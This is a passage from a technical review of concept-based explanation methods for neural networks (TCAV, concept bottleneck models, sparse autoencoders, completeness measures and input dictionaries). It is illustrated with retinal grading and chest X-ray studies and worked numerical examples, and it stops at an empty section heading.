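# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: open problems and uses in the sciences

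## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms of properties that a person can recognise and name. If an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", the explanation might be that stripes raised the score for that label. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers from examples, so nobody writes down the rule that the network follows, and inspecting the numbers one by one does not reveal it. Most methods explain a network's output in terms of its raw inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Research on concept-based explanations grew quickly after 2017, and medicine was among its first applications.

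### A graded photograph of the retina

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using a photograph of the back of the eye. According to *HierarchiRetina* (2026), human graders usually begin by judging whether the eye has the disease at all. They then search for the particular lesions on which the grade depends, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls), haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Neural networks now match specialists at deciding which patients to refer, but most predict the grade directly from the photograph.

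Suppose a network assigns grade 2 and the doctor wants to know why. The usual explanation is a heatmap, a copy of the photograph coloured to mark the pixels that most influenced the output. The bright patch may cover a haemorrhage, a stretch of healthy vessel and some glare from the camera, and the doctor can't tell from the heatmap which of them influenced the grade. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as the gap between where a network is looking and what it is seeing. Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, add that a heatmap does not quantify how important the patch was. Each heatmap also covers only one photograph, so a doctor who wants to know how the network treats grade 2 in general has to look through many heatmaps and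 guess.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* how badly people can misread heatmaps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, then removed the captions to find out whether a network had relied on the object or on the words. Fifty crowd workers used heatmaps to rate how much the object and the caption had each mattered to the network. They got the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Workers who were wrong were about as likely to be very confident as workers who were right. The study tested only two heatmap methods and included no doctors, so the result may not apply to heatmaps in general, but such misplaced confidence would be a serious problem in a clinic.

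### Concepts, activations and directions

Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. Poeta and colleagues quote a definition that admits any abstraction, even "an idea", and then sort the concepts in the literature into four types: concepts that people define in advance, such as "beak" for a bird classifier; clusters of similar samples that a network has formed; typical training samples or parts of them; and phrases from a written description of a class. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function that gives every possible input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, is stricter and counts only interpretable features that the model uses.

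The strict definition assumes what anyone judging an explanation needs to check. It is safer to define a concept as a property that a person can recognise and name, and that serves as the unit of an explanation. "Microaneurysm" is then a concept whether or not a given network uses it.

A network computes in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. The list of numbers a layer produces for one input is called its activation. In DenseNet-121, the network that Storås and Sundgaard found worked best on their retinal photographs, the layer just before the output produces 1,024 numbers per image. The score for each grade is a weighted sum of those numbers.

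If a layer produced only two numbers, each photograph would be a dot on a graph, with the first number as its horizontal position and the second as its vertical position. Suppose the dots for photographs that contain microaneurysms are red and the rest are blue. If the red dots gather towards the upper left and the blue ones towards the lower right, a straight line can separate them. The direction for "microaneurysm" is an arrow at right angles to that line, pointing to the red side. The further a dot lies along the arrow, the more strongly its activation signals the concept. The same geometry applies in 1,024 dimensions, although it can't be drawn. Kim and colleagues named such an arrow a concept activation vector, or CAV.

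Earlier work, in which simple linear classifiers found meaningful directions, gives some support to the idea that concepts lie along straight directions. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, still list it as an assumption, and one that networks with built-in concepts can do without. The examples of a concept might instead form a ring around the other examples, and then no straight direction would separate the two groups. Kim and colleagues also warn that a random set of photographs yields a direction too, so finding a direction doesn't show that it represents a concept.

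### Three ways to obtain one

One approach tests a trained network for a concept chosen by the user. The user collects inputs with and without the concept, finds the concept's direction in a layer, and measures how often a step along that direction would raise the score for a class. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). It needs labelled examples of the concept, though often not many. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in one case, and Storås and Sundgaard used 45 photographs with each lesion and 45 without. TCAV is meant to let a doctor ask about any concept after training, without changing the network, and get one number for a whole class, such as a disease grade. It cannot reveal concepts that nobody thought to test. A high score shows that a concept is related to the prediction, but Yeh and colleagues point out that users may find several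 mildly related concepts and miss the decisive one.

One can also build a network that computes its output from named concepts, instead of analyzing a network that is already trained. A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether each concept is present and then computes its output from those predictions alone. This requires new training, with images labeled for the concepts as well as the output. Such images are scarce. Storås and Sundgaard drew on seven public datasets, and only one of them, with 1,842 photographs, had labels for both the grade and all six lesions they wanted. For an ordinary grading network, they could use four datasets with about 42,000 photographs in total. Because the concepts are part of the computation, a user can overwrite a wrong one and see how the grade changes.

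Discovery works in the opposite order and names the concepts last. Researchers collect a network's activations and train a second model to rewrite them as combinations of separate entries. They then try to name each entry, usually by looking at the inputs that trigger it most, and estimate how much it contributes to the output. A common choice for the second model is a sparse autoencoder, which allows only a few entries to be active for any one input. The approach needs neither concept labels nor retraining of the original network, but somebody has to name the entries, and some may match nothing that anyone has a word for. Researchers hope it will reveal concepts that nobody had thought to list. As Kůr and colleagues make explicit, the entries usually rebuild the activation only approximately, so an explanation built on them describes a reconstructed prediction that may differ from the original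 one.

Much of the work on discovery concerns foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. One example is RETFound, which was trained on a large collection of retinal photographs. A foundation model may not output a grade or diagnosis, so an inventory of what its activations contain is more useful than a test against one class score. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten active entries per image preserved 87.8% of medical foundation models' performance on later tasks. A language model judged whether each entry stood for a single concept, which takes little human effort but does not show whether a radiologist would have agreed.

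These approaches overlap. Some networks, for example, learn typical image parts without concept labels and must base their predictions on those parts, so their concepts are both built-in and discovered.

### Readable, used, relevant

An explanation that mentions a concept can contain three different claims. The first is that the concept is readable, meaning that someone can recover it from the activations. The second is that the network uses the concept, so that changing it inside the network would change the output. The third is that the concept is relevant in the world, for instance to a disease. Researchers and their readers easily confuse these claims.

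The sheet of paper shows that a concept can be readable from a layer even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the network computes its disease score by adding the two numbers of the activation. A photograph at (3, 3) scores 6. If we move it along the microaneurysm arrow, up and to the left, to (2, 4), it still scores 6. We can read microaneurysms off this layer without error, but they don't affect the score. For this reason, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, caution against reading too much into a probe, which is a separate classifier that researchers train to read a concept from activations. The probe may have learned a correlation that the network doesn't use.

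Chest X-rays provide a real example. Earlier work had shown that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists apparently cannot do, and that the activations of a network trained only to detect disease can also be used to predict race. This raised the worry that such networks use race in their diagnoses. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated the test with controls. They froze a disease-detection network and trained a new last layer on its activations to predict race. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new layer scored 0.78 for White patients, 0.80 for Asian patients and 0.78 for Black patients. The same test on a network trained on ordinary photographs, which had never processed an X-ray, gave 0.77, 0.79 and 0.78. Even a network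 with random weights reached between 0.67 and 0.75. Race could therefore be predicted from the activations of all three networks, including the two that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays.

To test whether the disease network used race or sex, Glocker and colleagues checked whether patients of different race or sex separated along the directions in which the network separated sick from healthy patients. They saw no obvious pattern and found no strong evidence that the network used race, but this doesn't rule out that it did. Some of their statistical tests found associations between race and the network's outputs, and the network was worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients. Age did show a pattern, with younger patients clustering with the "no finding" label. Age could therefore be read from the network and lined up with its output, and there was a medical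 reason for this, since disease becomes more common with age.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, reach the less reassuring conclusion that medical networks do take demographic shortcuts. They accept that a network can encode a patient's demographics without using them, and they found such information in the activations of networks for skin images, retinopathy and chest X-rays. But among the many chest X-ray networks they compared, those that encoded age or race more strongly also had larger gaps in error rates between the corresponding groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in ruling out disease and 0.71 for race in detecting fluid. This is better evidence than merely being able to read demographics from the activations, because it concerns how the networks behave. However, a correlation across networks cannot establish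 what any single network does with the information, and something in the training settings could cause both the stronger encoding and the larger gaps.

### What scientists want them for

The most immediate reason to use concept-based explanations is to catch a network that relies on the wrong cue. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, report signs that pretrained image models react to the retina's size and position in the frame, which depend on how the photograph was taken. A heatmap is poorly suited to exposing a cue such as scale, which is not located at any particular pixel. Someone who suspects that a network relies on scale can collect photographs at two scales and test for scale as a concept. The problem grows when many systems are built on the same foundation model. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography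 Deep Learning Foundation Models* compared one such model with a network trained only for disease detection. Male and female patients separated visibly along all four of the foundation model's main directions of variation, but showed no obvious separation in the other network. This result shows that information about sex is readable from the foundation model, but each system built on it would need its own check for whether it uses that information.

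Experts also want to correct the errors they find in a model. When Kim and colleagues used TCAV to test a network that grades retinopathy, aneurysms that doctors associate with a higher grade had a high score for grade 1 (mild), and the network did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight for mild cases, which TCAV does not allow.

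Users can correct a bottleneck model's concept predictions, but this helps less than one might hope. When Storås and Sundgaard corrected wrong lesion predictions only on the photographs their model had misgraded, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each grade) rose from 56.0% to 69.4%. Correcting them on all the test photographs raised it only to 59.0%, and plain accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%. The smaller gain is the realistic one because a clinic does not know beforehand which photographs the model has misgraded.

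The most ambitious hope is to learn something new from the network. Glocker and colleagues recount that networks can estimate a patient's age, smoking status and blood pressure from a retinal photograph. Identifying what in the photograph carries that information might give medicine a new diagnostic sign. So far the results are mostly rediscoveries. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recovered anatomical structures from ecological images without any labels for body parts, and leaves new findings to future work with domain experts. In *Exploring the Latent Structure of AMD Severity Using Retinal Foundation Models* (2026), a study of age-related macular degeneration, dimensions of a foundation model's activations were associated with drusen (deposits under the retina) and pigment changes, both of which eye doctors already look for. Such rediscoveries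 are a useful check, since a method that missed drusen would be hard to trust. But they don't show whether a dimension that matches no known sign is a discovery or an artifact of the camera.

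## Choosing the concepts and the examples that define them

To explain why a network gave a retinal photograph grade 2, researchers have to choose which concepts the explanation may mention. They make this choice at the start when they test a network or build a bottleneck model, and later when they use a discovery method. The list of concepts might contain the six lesions that doctors grade by, a hundred finer signs, or phrases that a language model suggested. Every result that follows depends on this list and on the labelled images that define the concepts.

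### Who proposes the list

In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on bottleneck models. They separated deciding which concepts to use and what they mean from detecting those concepts in the data, two jobs that earlier work often treated as one. Different people or programs can do each job. For example, a doctor can write the list of lesions and software can detect them.

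Experts are the obvious source of concepts where a field has an agreed vocabulary. An eye doctor, for example, can compare an explanation that mentions haemorrhages with the grading rules. But experts list what they already believe matters, and Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that concepts suggested by people may carry confirmation bias. If a network relied on glare from the camera, a list of six lesions would not reveal it. It therefore makes sense to add a few suspected nuisances, such as glare or image scale, to the list.

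Where no expert list exists, researchers now often ask a language model which features identify each class. This takes little effort and works for thousands of classes. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting lists can include concepts that are irrelevant or impossible to see in an image, and that these still affect the predictions. "Migrates in autumn" may be true of a bird, but if that concept affects how the network classifies a photograph, the network must be responding to something else. Asking a person to mark each proposed concept in a handful of images would catch most of these concepts.

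### How fine the concepts should be

A broad concept is easy to label and understand, but it may not separate the cases that need explaining. For example, "lesion" cannot explain why one photograph is grade 1 and another is grade 3 if both contain lesions. A very fine concept, such as "microaneurysm close to the centre of the retina", might separate them, but it has fewer examples and annotators are more likely to disagree about it. Users also cannot always build the fine concept by combining coarser ones. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that having the concepts "fluffy" and "ear" does not imply having "fluffy ear".

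How concepts are grouped also matters. As Lee and colleagues illustrate, grouping "dog" and "cat" under "pet" makes it easier to predict that they appear near people than grouping them by zoology does. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes some bottleneck models that keep both levels, with fine concepts arranged under coarse ones.

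One warning sign is a concept that is harder to learn than the class it is supposed to explain. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network recognises beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by training simple linear classifiers to detect concepts from a network's activations. They scored the classifiers by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with the concept above images without it, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, against 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers explain with them. For a set of bird photographs, the figures were 2.3% for concepts such as bill shape and 65.9% for the species.

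Individual explanations also used concepts that were harder to learn than the class they explained. An existing method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by five concepts that all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Ramaswamy and colleagues picked ten scene classes at random, and each had at least one concept in its top five that was harder to learn than the class. They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

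That rule may be too strict. A network could combine several unreliable cues into a reliable prediction, and a low score can also come from having few or careless labels. The scores also depend on which activations the classifiers are given. Debole and colleagues later trained a bottleneck model on expert labels for the same bird dataset, and it ranked an image with a concept above one without it 91% of the time on average. The two measures are not comparable, because average precision tends to be much lower for rare concepts, but the later result suggests that a network can learn these bird concepts if it trains on them. It doesn't show that a network trained only to name species has learned them, and explaining such a network with these concepts would imply that it has.

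### How many concepts a person can use

Some methods have used more concepts than a person could check. Ramaswamy and colleagues count 1,197 concepts in one method, 660 in another and 112 in the standard bottleneck model for birds. They recruited 125 people online to find out how many concepts were useful. Participants saw ten images each, ticked which of the listed concepts were present, and guessed which of four scene classes the network had predicted. A comparison group was given ten example images of each class instead of concepts.

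| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Network's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | not applicable | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column gives the accuracy of the class implied by the participants' ticks. With longer lists, participants took more time and made more oversights, and they were no better at predicting the network's output. Even with the shortest list, they did barely better than participants who saw example images, and individual results varied widely. When participants could trade simplicity against accuracy, 82% chose an explanation with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose one with 64.

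Ramaswamy and colleagues take 32 concepts as the upper limit. This reflects only what participants said they would accept, since nobody had to work with more than 32, and recognition had already dropped between 8 and 16. The participants also knew little about machine learning. Developers looking for a fault may accept a longer list, and doctors who look for the same six lesions every day may overlook fewer of them.

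Later bottleneck models have dealt with part of this problem. Many keep each explanation short by adding a training penalty that leaves only a few concepts with any weight for each class. But the full vocabularies have grown. Debole and colleagues report that some bird classifiers were originally evaluated with up to ten thousand machine-written concepts. They suspect that a very large list passes more information to the prediction even when the concepts are meaningless. Knab and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem to find a list that is sufficient for the task yet small enough to inspect. Shortening a list can also make the explanation less faithful to the network.

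### Whether the list is complete

A list of concepts can be short, clear and easy to learn but still omit information that the prediction depends on. Completeness is how much of that information the concepts carry. Yeh and colleagues measure it by discarding everything except the concepts and checking how much of the network's accuracy remains.

They split the network at one layer. The first part turns an input x into an activation, and the second part, h, turns the activation into a class. For each concept they compute how far the activation lies along the concept's direction, and they set small values to zero. This gives a list of concept scores, v(x). A surrogate, g, then tries to rebuild an activation from those scores alone, and h classifies the rebuilt activation. The completeness score η (eta) is

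**η = (C − R) / (F − R)**

where

- C is the highest accuracy that any surrogate can reach, or the maximum over g of P[h(g(v(x))) = y], with y the correct label;
- F is the accuracy of the original network, P[f(x) = y];
- R is the accuracy of random guessing.

A score of 1 means predictions made from the concepts alone are as accurate as the network's own, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. Nobody can try every surrogate, so Yeh and colleagues trained one, a small neural network with 500 hidden units. On a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy, four discovered concepts scored 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, predictions from those four concepts were about 89% accurate (0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4).

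A high score does not prove that the list contains what the network uses. Suppose a network refers patients to a specialist whenever a photograph shows haemorrhages, and microaneurysms have no effect on its output. We try it on 1,000 photographs, of which 500 show haemorrhages, and it is always right, so F is 1 and R is 0.5. Our list contains only "microaneurysm". Of the 500 photographs with haemorrhages, 450 also show microaneurysms, and of the 500 without, 50 do. A surrogate that refers everyone with microaneurysms gets 450 referrals and 450 non-referrals right. C is therefore 0.9, and

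η = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

The list omits the only concept the network uses and still scores 0.8. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula that shows why, for the case of one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction. Each referral counts as +1 and each non-referral as −1, and the averages for photographs with and without the concept are 0.8 and −0.8. Each group contains half of the photographs, so weighting the averages by ½ and ignoring their signs gives a total of 0.8. C is then ½ + ½ × 0.8, again 0.9. The formula contains only these averages, so it cannot distinguish a concept that the network uses from one that merely accompanies it.

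The mistake would show up at a second clinic where the two lesions occurred independently. There C would fall to 0.5 and the score to 0, although the network had not changed. Adding "haemorrhage" to the list would raise the score to 1 at both clinics. Without a second clinic, a user can find the mistake by looking at the 100 photographs that show only one of the lesions, because the surrogate gets all of them wrong. If we had built a bottleneck model from the original list, without "haemorrhage", information about haemorrhages could also have leaked into the predicted value for microaneurysms.

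Completeness can also mislead in the opposite direction. Yeh and colleagues describe a network whose output is 1 when an odd number of concepts is present, with each concept present half the time, independently of the others. Knowing whether each concept but one is present leaves the output a guess, so a list missing one concept scores 0, and adding that concept raises the score to 1. To divide the credit fairly, they use the Shapley value, a standard method from game theory that averages how much each concept adds to the score over every order of adding the concepts. In this example, every concept gets an equal share.

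The score also measures how often the surrogate's labels are correct, not how often they match the network's. A surrogate and a network that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of the inputs. Anyone who wants to explain the network's errors as well as its successes should therefore measure agreement too.

### Which examples define a concept

Most methods learn a concept such as "microaneurysm" from two sets of photographs, one with microaneurysms and one without, and define the concept as whatever distinguishes the two sets. If all the photographs with microaneurysms came from one camera and all those without came from another, the learned direction could equally represent the camera. Researchers should therefore choose the examples without the concept as carefully as those with it, so that the two sets are alike in every other respect.

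Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that an explanation can change greatly when only the examples change. They explained the same network, which assigns photographs to one of 365 scene types, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), two parts of the Broden collection with separate images and labels. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for an ice-hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". For a cornfield, the important concepts were fields, plants, sky and streetlights in one explanation, and tyres, sky, dogs, water and signboards in the other.

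Other methods were no more stable. One that names individual neurons gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 neurons compared, depending on the dataset. For example, it labelled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned a direction for each of 32 concepts from each dataset and compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was below 0.1, although the directions separated images with and without the concept well in both datasets. Two samples from a single dataset would also give somewhat different directions, so the datasets may not account for the whole difference. Still, more than one direction can evidently perform well on the same examples.

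Objects appear at different rates in the two datasets. Dogs are in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, which may be why "dog" appeared in the explanation for the cornfield. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing concept examples that resemble the network's training data, though they acknowledge that few labelled datasets exist. An easier precaution is to repeat the analysis with a second set of examples. If the explanation changes, it depends partly on the choice of examples.

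### Experts or machines as labellers

Machine labelling can get around the shortage by adding concept labels to the same images the network was trained on. A vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together, takes a list of concepts and marks each one as present or absent in each image. Sinha and Zhang describe labelling by hand as more trustworthy but hard to scale, because people must label every concept.

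Debole and colleagues compared labels from three models with existing human labels. CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase, Grounding DINO draws a box around the thing named, and LLaVA answers a question about whether the concept is present. Each cell in the table gives precision (the share of assigned labels that were right), then recall (the share of true labels the model found), both averaged over the possible labels.

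| Labelling model | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO came close to the human labels on birds but failed on simple coloured shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-drawn scenes were too unlike the models' training images. If so, a general-purpose model could have similar trouble with retinal photographs and X-rays. Fine-grained visual concepts are another risk, since *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics* (2025) lists them among the known weaknesses of vision-language models.

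Bad labels are hard to notice because the final predictions can remain excellent. One bottleneck model trained on CLIP's scores predicted the recorded gender of celebrities with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.99, against 0.95 for a model trained on human labels. But its concepts averaged only 0.41 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75 for the human-labelled model. On the shapes dataset, the same method scored 0.96 for the prediction and 0.31 for the concepts. Averages below chance are odd for detectors trained on partly accurate labels, so the exact values may be unreliable. But the gap between good predictions and poor concepts appeared in all three datasets.

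These labelling models were small, and Debole and colleagues think larger ones might do better but would need more computation. They also suggest asking people to label the concepts on which the machine does worst. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) similarly refines machine-guided bottleneck models with as few human annotations as possible. The minimum check on machine labels for now is to have an expert label a random sample and to report the agreement for each concept, because the average can be good even when the detector for a crucial lesion is useless.

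### What a zero means

Labels and concept scores usually run from 0 to 1. According to Knab and colleagues, the convention in bottleneck models is that 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between mean it is uncertain or partly present. In practice, a zero can mean several things besides absence.

A concept may be marked absent because the evidence was unclear. Grounding DINO's users discard low-quality detections, so a blurred haemorrhage and a healthy retina can both be labelled "no haemorrhage". Similarly, Yeh and colleagues set small concept scores to zero, so a zero means only that the input is not close to the concept.

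A zero in a concept label may mean that the concept is absent or that nobody looked for it. Few retinal datasets label both the disease grade and every lesion, so anyone who merges them has to fill in the missing labels. Using zeros would teach the network that thousands of photographs contain no lesions when nobody had checked. A zero in a medical record is ambiguous in the same way if doctors write down only what they find.

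The opposite error also occurs. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which researchers covered the part of an image that contained a concept. The bottleneck models kept producing values for that concept, when the correct output would have been "not visible".

A doctor who reads "haemorrhage: 0" needs to know whether haemorrhage is absent, impossible to tell, or not assessed, and so does anyone who sets the value to zero to see how the grade changes. Some bottleneck models predict a probability distribution for each concept instead of a single number, which can separate "probably absent" from "impossible to tell". "Not assessed" needs its own marker, and training should skip those entries rather than count them as negatives.

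### Dictionaries that do not depend on the model

All the choices so far concern concepts that researchers look for in the activations of one network. A second network has different activations, so researchers have to start again, and they can't easily tell whether "microaneurysm" means the same in both. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, October 2026) proposes defining the concepts in the input instead. Its method, DictXAI, begins with a dictionary of patterns that have the same form as the input, such as small pieces of an image or short waveforms.

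For an input x and dictionary patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, the method looks for weights α₁, α₂ and so on that minimise

**½‖x − Σ αⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ|αⱼ|**

The first term is small when the weighted patterns add up to something close to the input. The second is small when few patterns have any weight, and λ sets the balance between the two. The method adds back the remainder, which is whatever the patterns fail to reproduce, before the network makes its prediction, so the network receives the original input and its output doesn't change. Existing techniques can then divide the output among the patterns. The simplest removes one pattern from the input and records how far the score drops: f(x) − f(x − αⱼdⱼ).

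The dictionary can come from three places:

- **Data.** An algorithm learns patterns that rebuild the inputs well. For handwritten digits, 800 learned patterns gave a reconstruction error of 0.017, but they are fragments of pen strokes without names.
- **A formula.** Each pattern has a known position, angle and size, so its meaning is explicit. About 10,000 such patterns still gave nearly twice the error on the digits.
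- **Measurement.** For samples of mixed microbes, the dictionary held 1,104 reference spectra from 23 microbes grown separately, so each pattern stands for a known organism.

The method does not require examples with and without each concept, and the same dictionary works for every network that takes the same kind of input. In the most convincing test, Schnake and colleagues explained a network that sorted heart recordings by whether one part of the heartbeat, the QRS complex, was narrow or wide. The explanation suggested that the network detected wide complexes and output "narrow" when it detected none. If so, noise that obscured the complexes should push the output towards "narrow". Moderate noise did this, but extreme noise had the opposite effect. Defaulting to "narrow" would be dangerous in medical use, because a poor recording could make a slow-conducting heart look normal.

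In another test, Schnake and colleagues added a mark to every handwritten 6 in a training set, removed the dictionary patterns that overlapped most with the mark, and trained a new network on the cleaned images. Its accuracy differed by 0 to 0.7 percentage points, depending on the mark, from that of a network that had never trained on marked images. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had given the procedure the mark's location. It shows that a dictionary can cleanly remove a known artifact, but not whether a user would have found it. They also left TCAV out of the comparison, since it has no direct way to remove a concept from an image.

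The method sacrifices abstraction. A microaneurysm can appear anywhere on the retina and in various sizes, and a fixed dictionary needs a separate pattern for each combination of position and size. The heart recordings already required 300,000 patterns, and Schnake and colleagues warn that the number can grow exponentially with the size of the input. The current version cannot handle raw text or images of varying size. It also does not show how the network combines the patterns in its internal layers, where a concept like "moderate disease" might be represented.

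A dictionary still leaves open who should choose the concepts. According to Schnake and colleagues' comparison, a dictionary written by experts cannot be used to discover anything new, and a learned one cannot be steered towards the concepts an expert wants. Two dictionaries can also give different explanations of the same network, much as ADE20k and Pascal did. The remainder provides a partial check. If much of the network's output traces back to the remainder, the dictionary has left out something important.

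## Testing a trained network for a named concept

Once researchers have chosen a concept and collected examples of it, they can use TCAV to test whether a trained network responds to it. For example, an eye doctor could use it to test whether microaneurysms push a grading network towards grade 2. The test needs access to the network's activations and to how its output changes with them.

### From examples to a score

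The procedure of Kim and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Collect photographs that show microaneurysms, and a second set of random photographs.
2. Pick one layer of the network and record its activations for both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. It learns a list of weights v and a number b such that v · a + b is positive for most activations a from the first set and negative for most from the second. (The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.) The weights, scaled to length 1, are the CAV.
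4. Take the photographs labelled grade 2 and compute the gradient of the grade 2 score for each one. The gradient has one number per entry of the activation, which gives how fast the score rises as that entry grows.
5. Take the dot product of each gradient with the CAV. A positive result means that a tiny step along the CAV would raise the score.
6. Count the share of positive results.
7. Repeat everything with other random sets, and compare the scores with those of CAVs that stand for nothing.

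In symbols, the sensitivity of class k to the concept for input x is

**S(x) = ∇hₖ(a(x)) · v**

where a(x) is the activation and hₖ is the part of the network that turns an activation into the score for class k. Then

**TCAV score = (class-k inputs with S(x) > 0) / (all class-k inputs).**

This example uses a layer with two numbers, five photographs and the CAV (0.6, 0.8). The last column repeats the calculation with a slightly different CAV, like one that another random set might produce.

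| Photograph | Gradient | Product with (0.6, 0.8) | Product with (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.22 |

With either CAV, four of the five products are positive and the score is 0.8. But the products for photographs 3 and 4 change sign between the two CAVs, even though the CAVs are only 16 degrees apart. The two CAVs therefore lead to opposite conclusions about microaneurysms for those photographs. A stable score for a class doesn't mean that the explanation of any one photograph is stable.

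The score also ignores the size of each product. If the gradient for photograph 4 were (100, −100), its product with the first CAV would be −20 and the average product over the five photographs would be strongly negative, but the score would still be 0.8. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the sizes instead. However, sizes are hard to compare between layers because they depend on the scale of each layer's numbers.

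A high score also doesn't mean that microaneurysms make the network choose grade 2, because a step along the CAV might raise the network's score for grade 3 even more. And since the gradient describes only the effect of a tiny step, it may be a poor guide to the effect of adding or removing a whole lesion.

The count is useless at some layers. In DenseNet-121, the retinal network described earlier, each grade's score is a weighted sum of the last 1,024 numbers, so the gradient at that layer is the same list of weights for every photograph. Its product with a given CAV is therefore also the same for every photograph, and Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that any single CAV at such a layer must score 0 or 1. The earlier example network adds the two numbers of its activation and doesn't use microaneurysms, whose direction is (−1, 1). Its gradient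 is always (1, 1), so every product is 0 and the score is 0. If a different random set tilted the CAV to (−1, 1.01), every product would be slightly positive and the score would jump to 1.

### What the significance test covers

Because even a meaningless CAV yields a score, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless CAV. In one layer of a standard image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the score was not significantly different from 0.5.

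Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores with a measured baseline. They train extra CAVs to separate one random set from another, then test whether the average score of these CAVs differs from that of the concept's CAVs. They use 30 CAVs per concept and accept a result if p is below 0.01. Measuring the baseline is safer than assuming it is 0.5, although it is often close to that value.

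A statistically significant result can still be trivial. Suppose the scores from 500 repeats average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average is more than four standard errors above 0.5, so it passes the test easily, even though the concept barely shifts the score from 0.5.

Every repeat also uses the same concept photographs, so the test measures only the variation from the random sets. It cannot detect a fault in the concept photographs, such as all of them coming from one camera.

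Some evidence suggests that TCAV gives the right answer when the examples are clean. Kim and colleagues tested it on the captioned pictures from their heatmap study, using four networks whose training captions were wrong to different degrees. For cabs, accuracy on pictures without captions was high, and the object scored higher than the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, this accuracy rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the object. This was an easy case because the researchers could isolate the caption by shuffling all the other pixels, which can't be done as neatly for a microaneurysm in a diseased retina.

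### Layers that disagree

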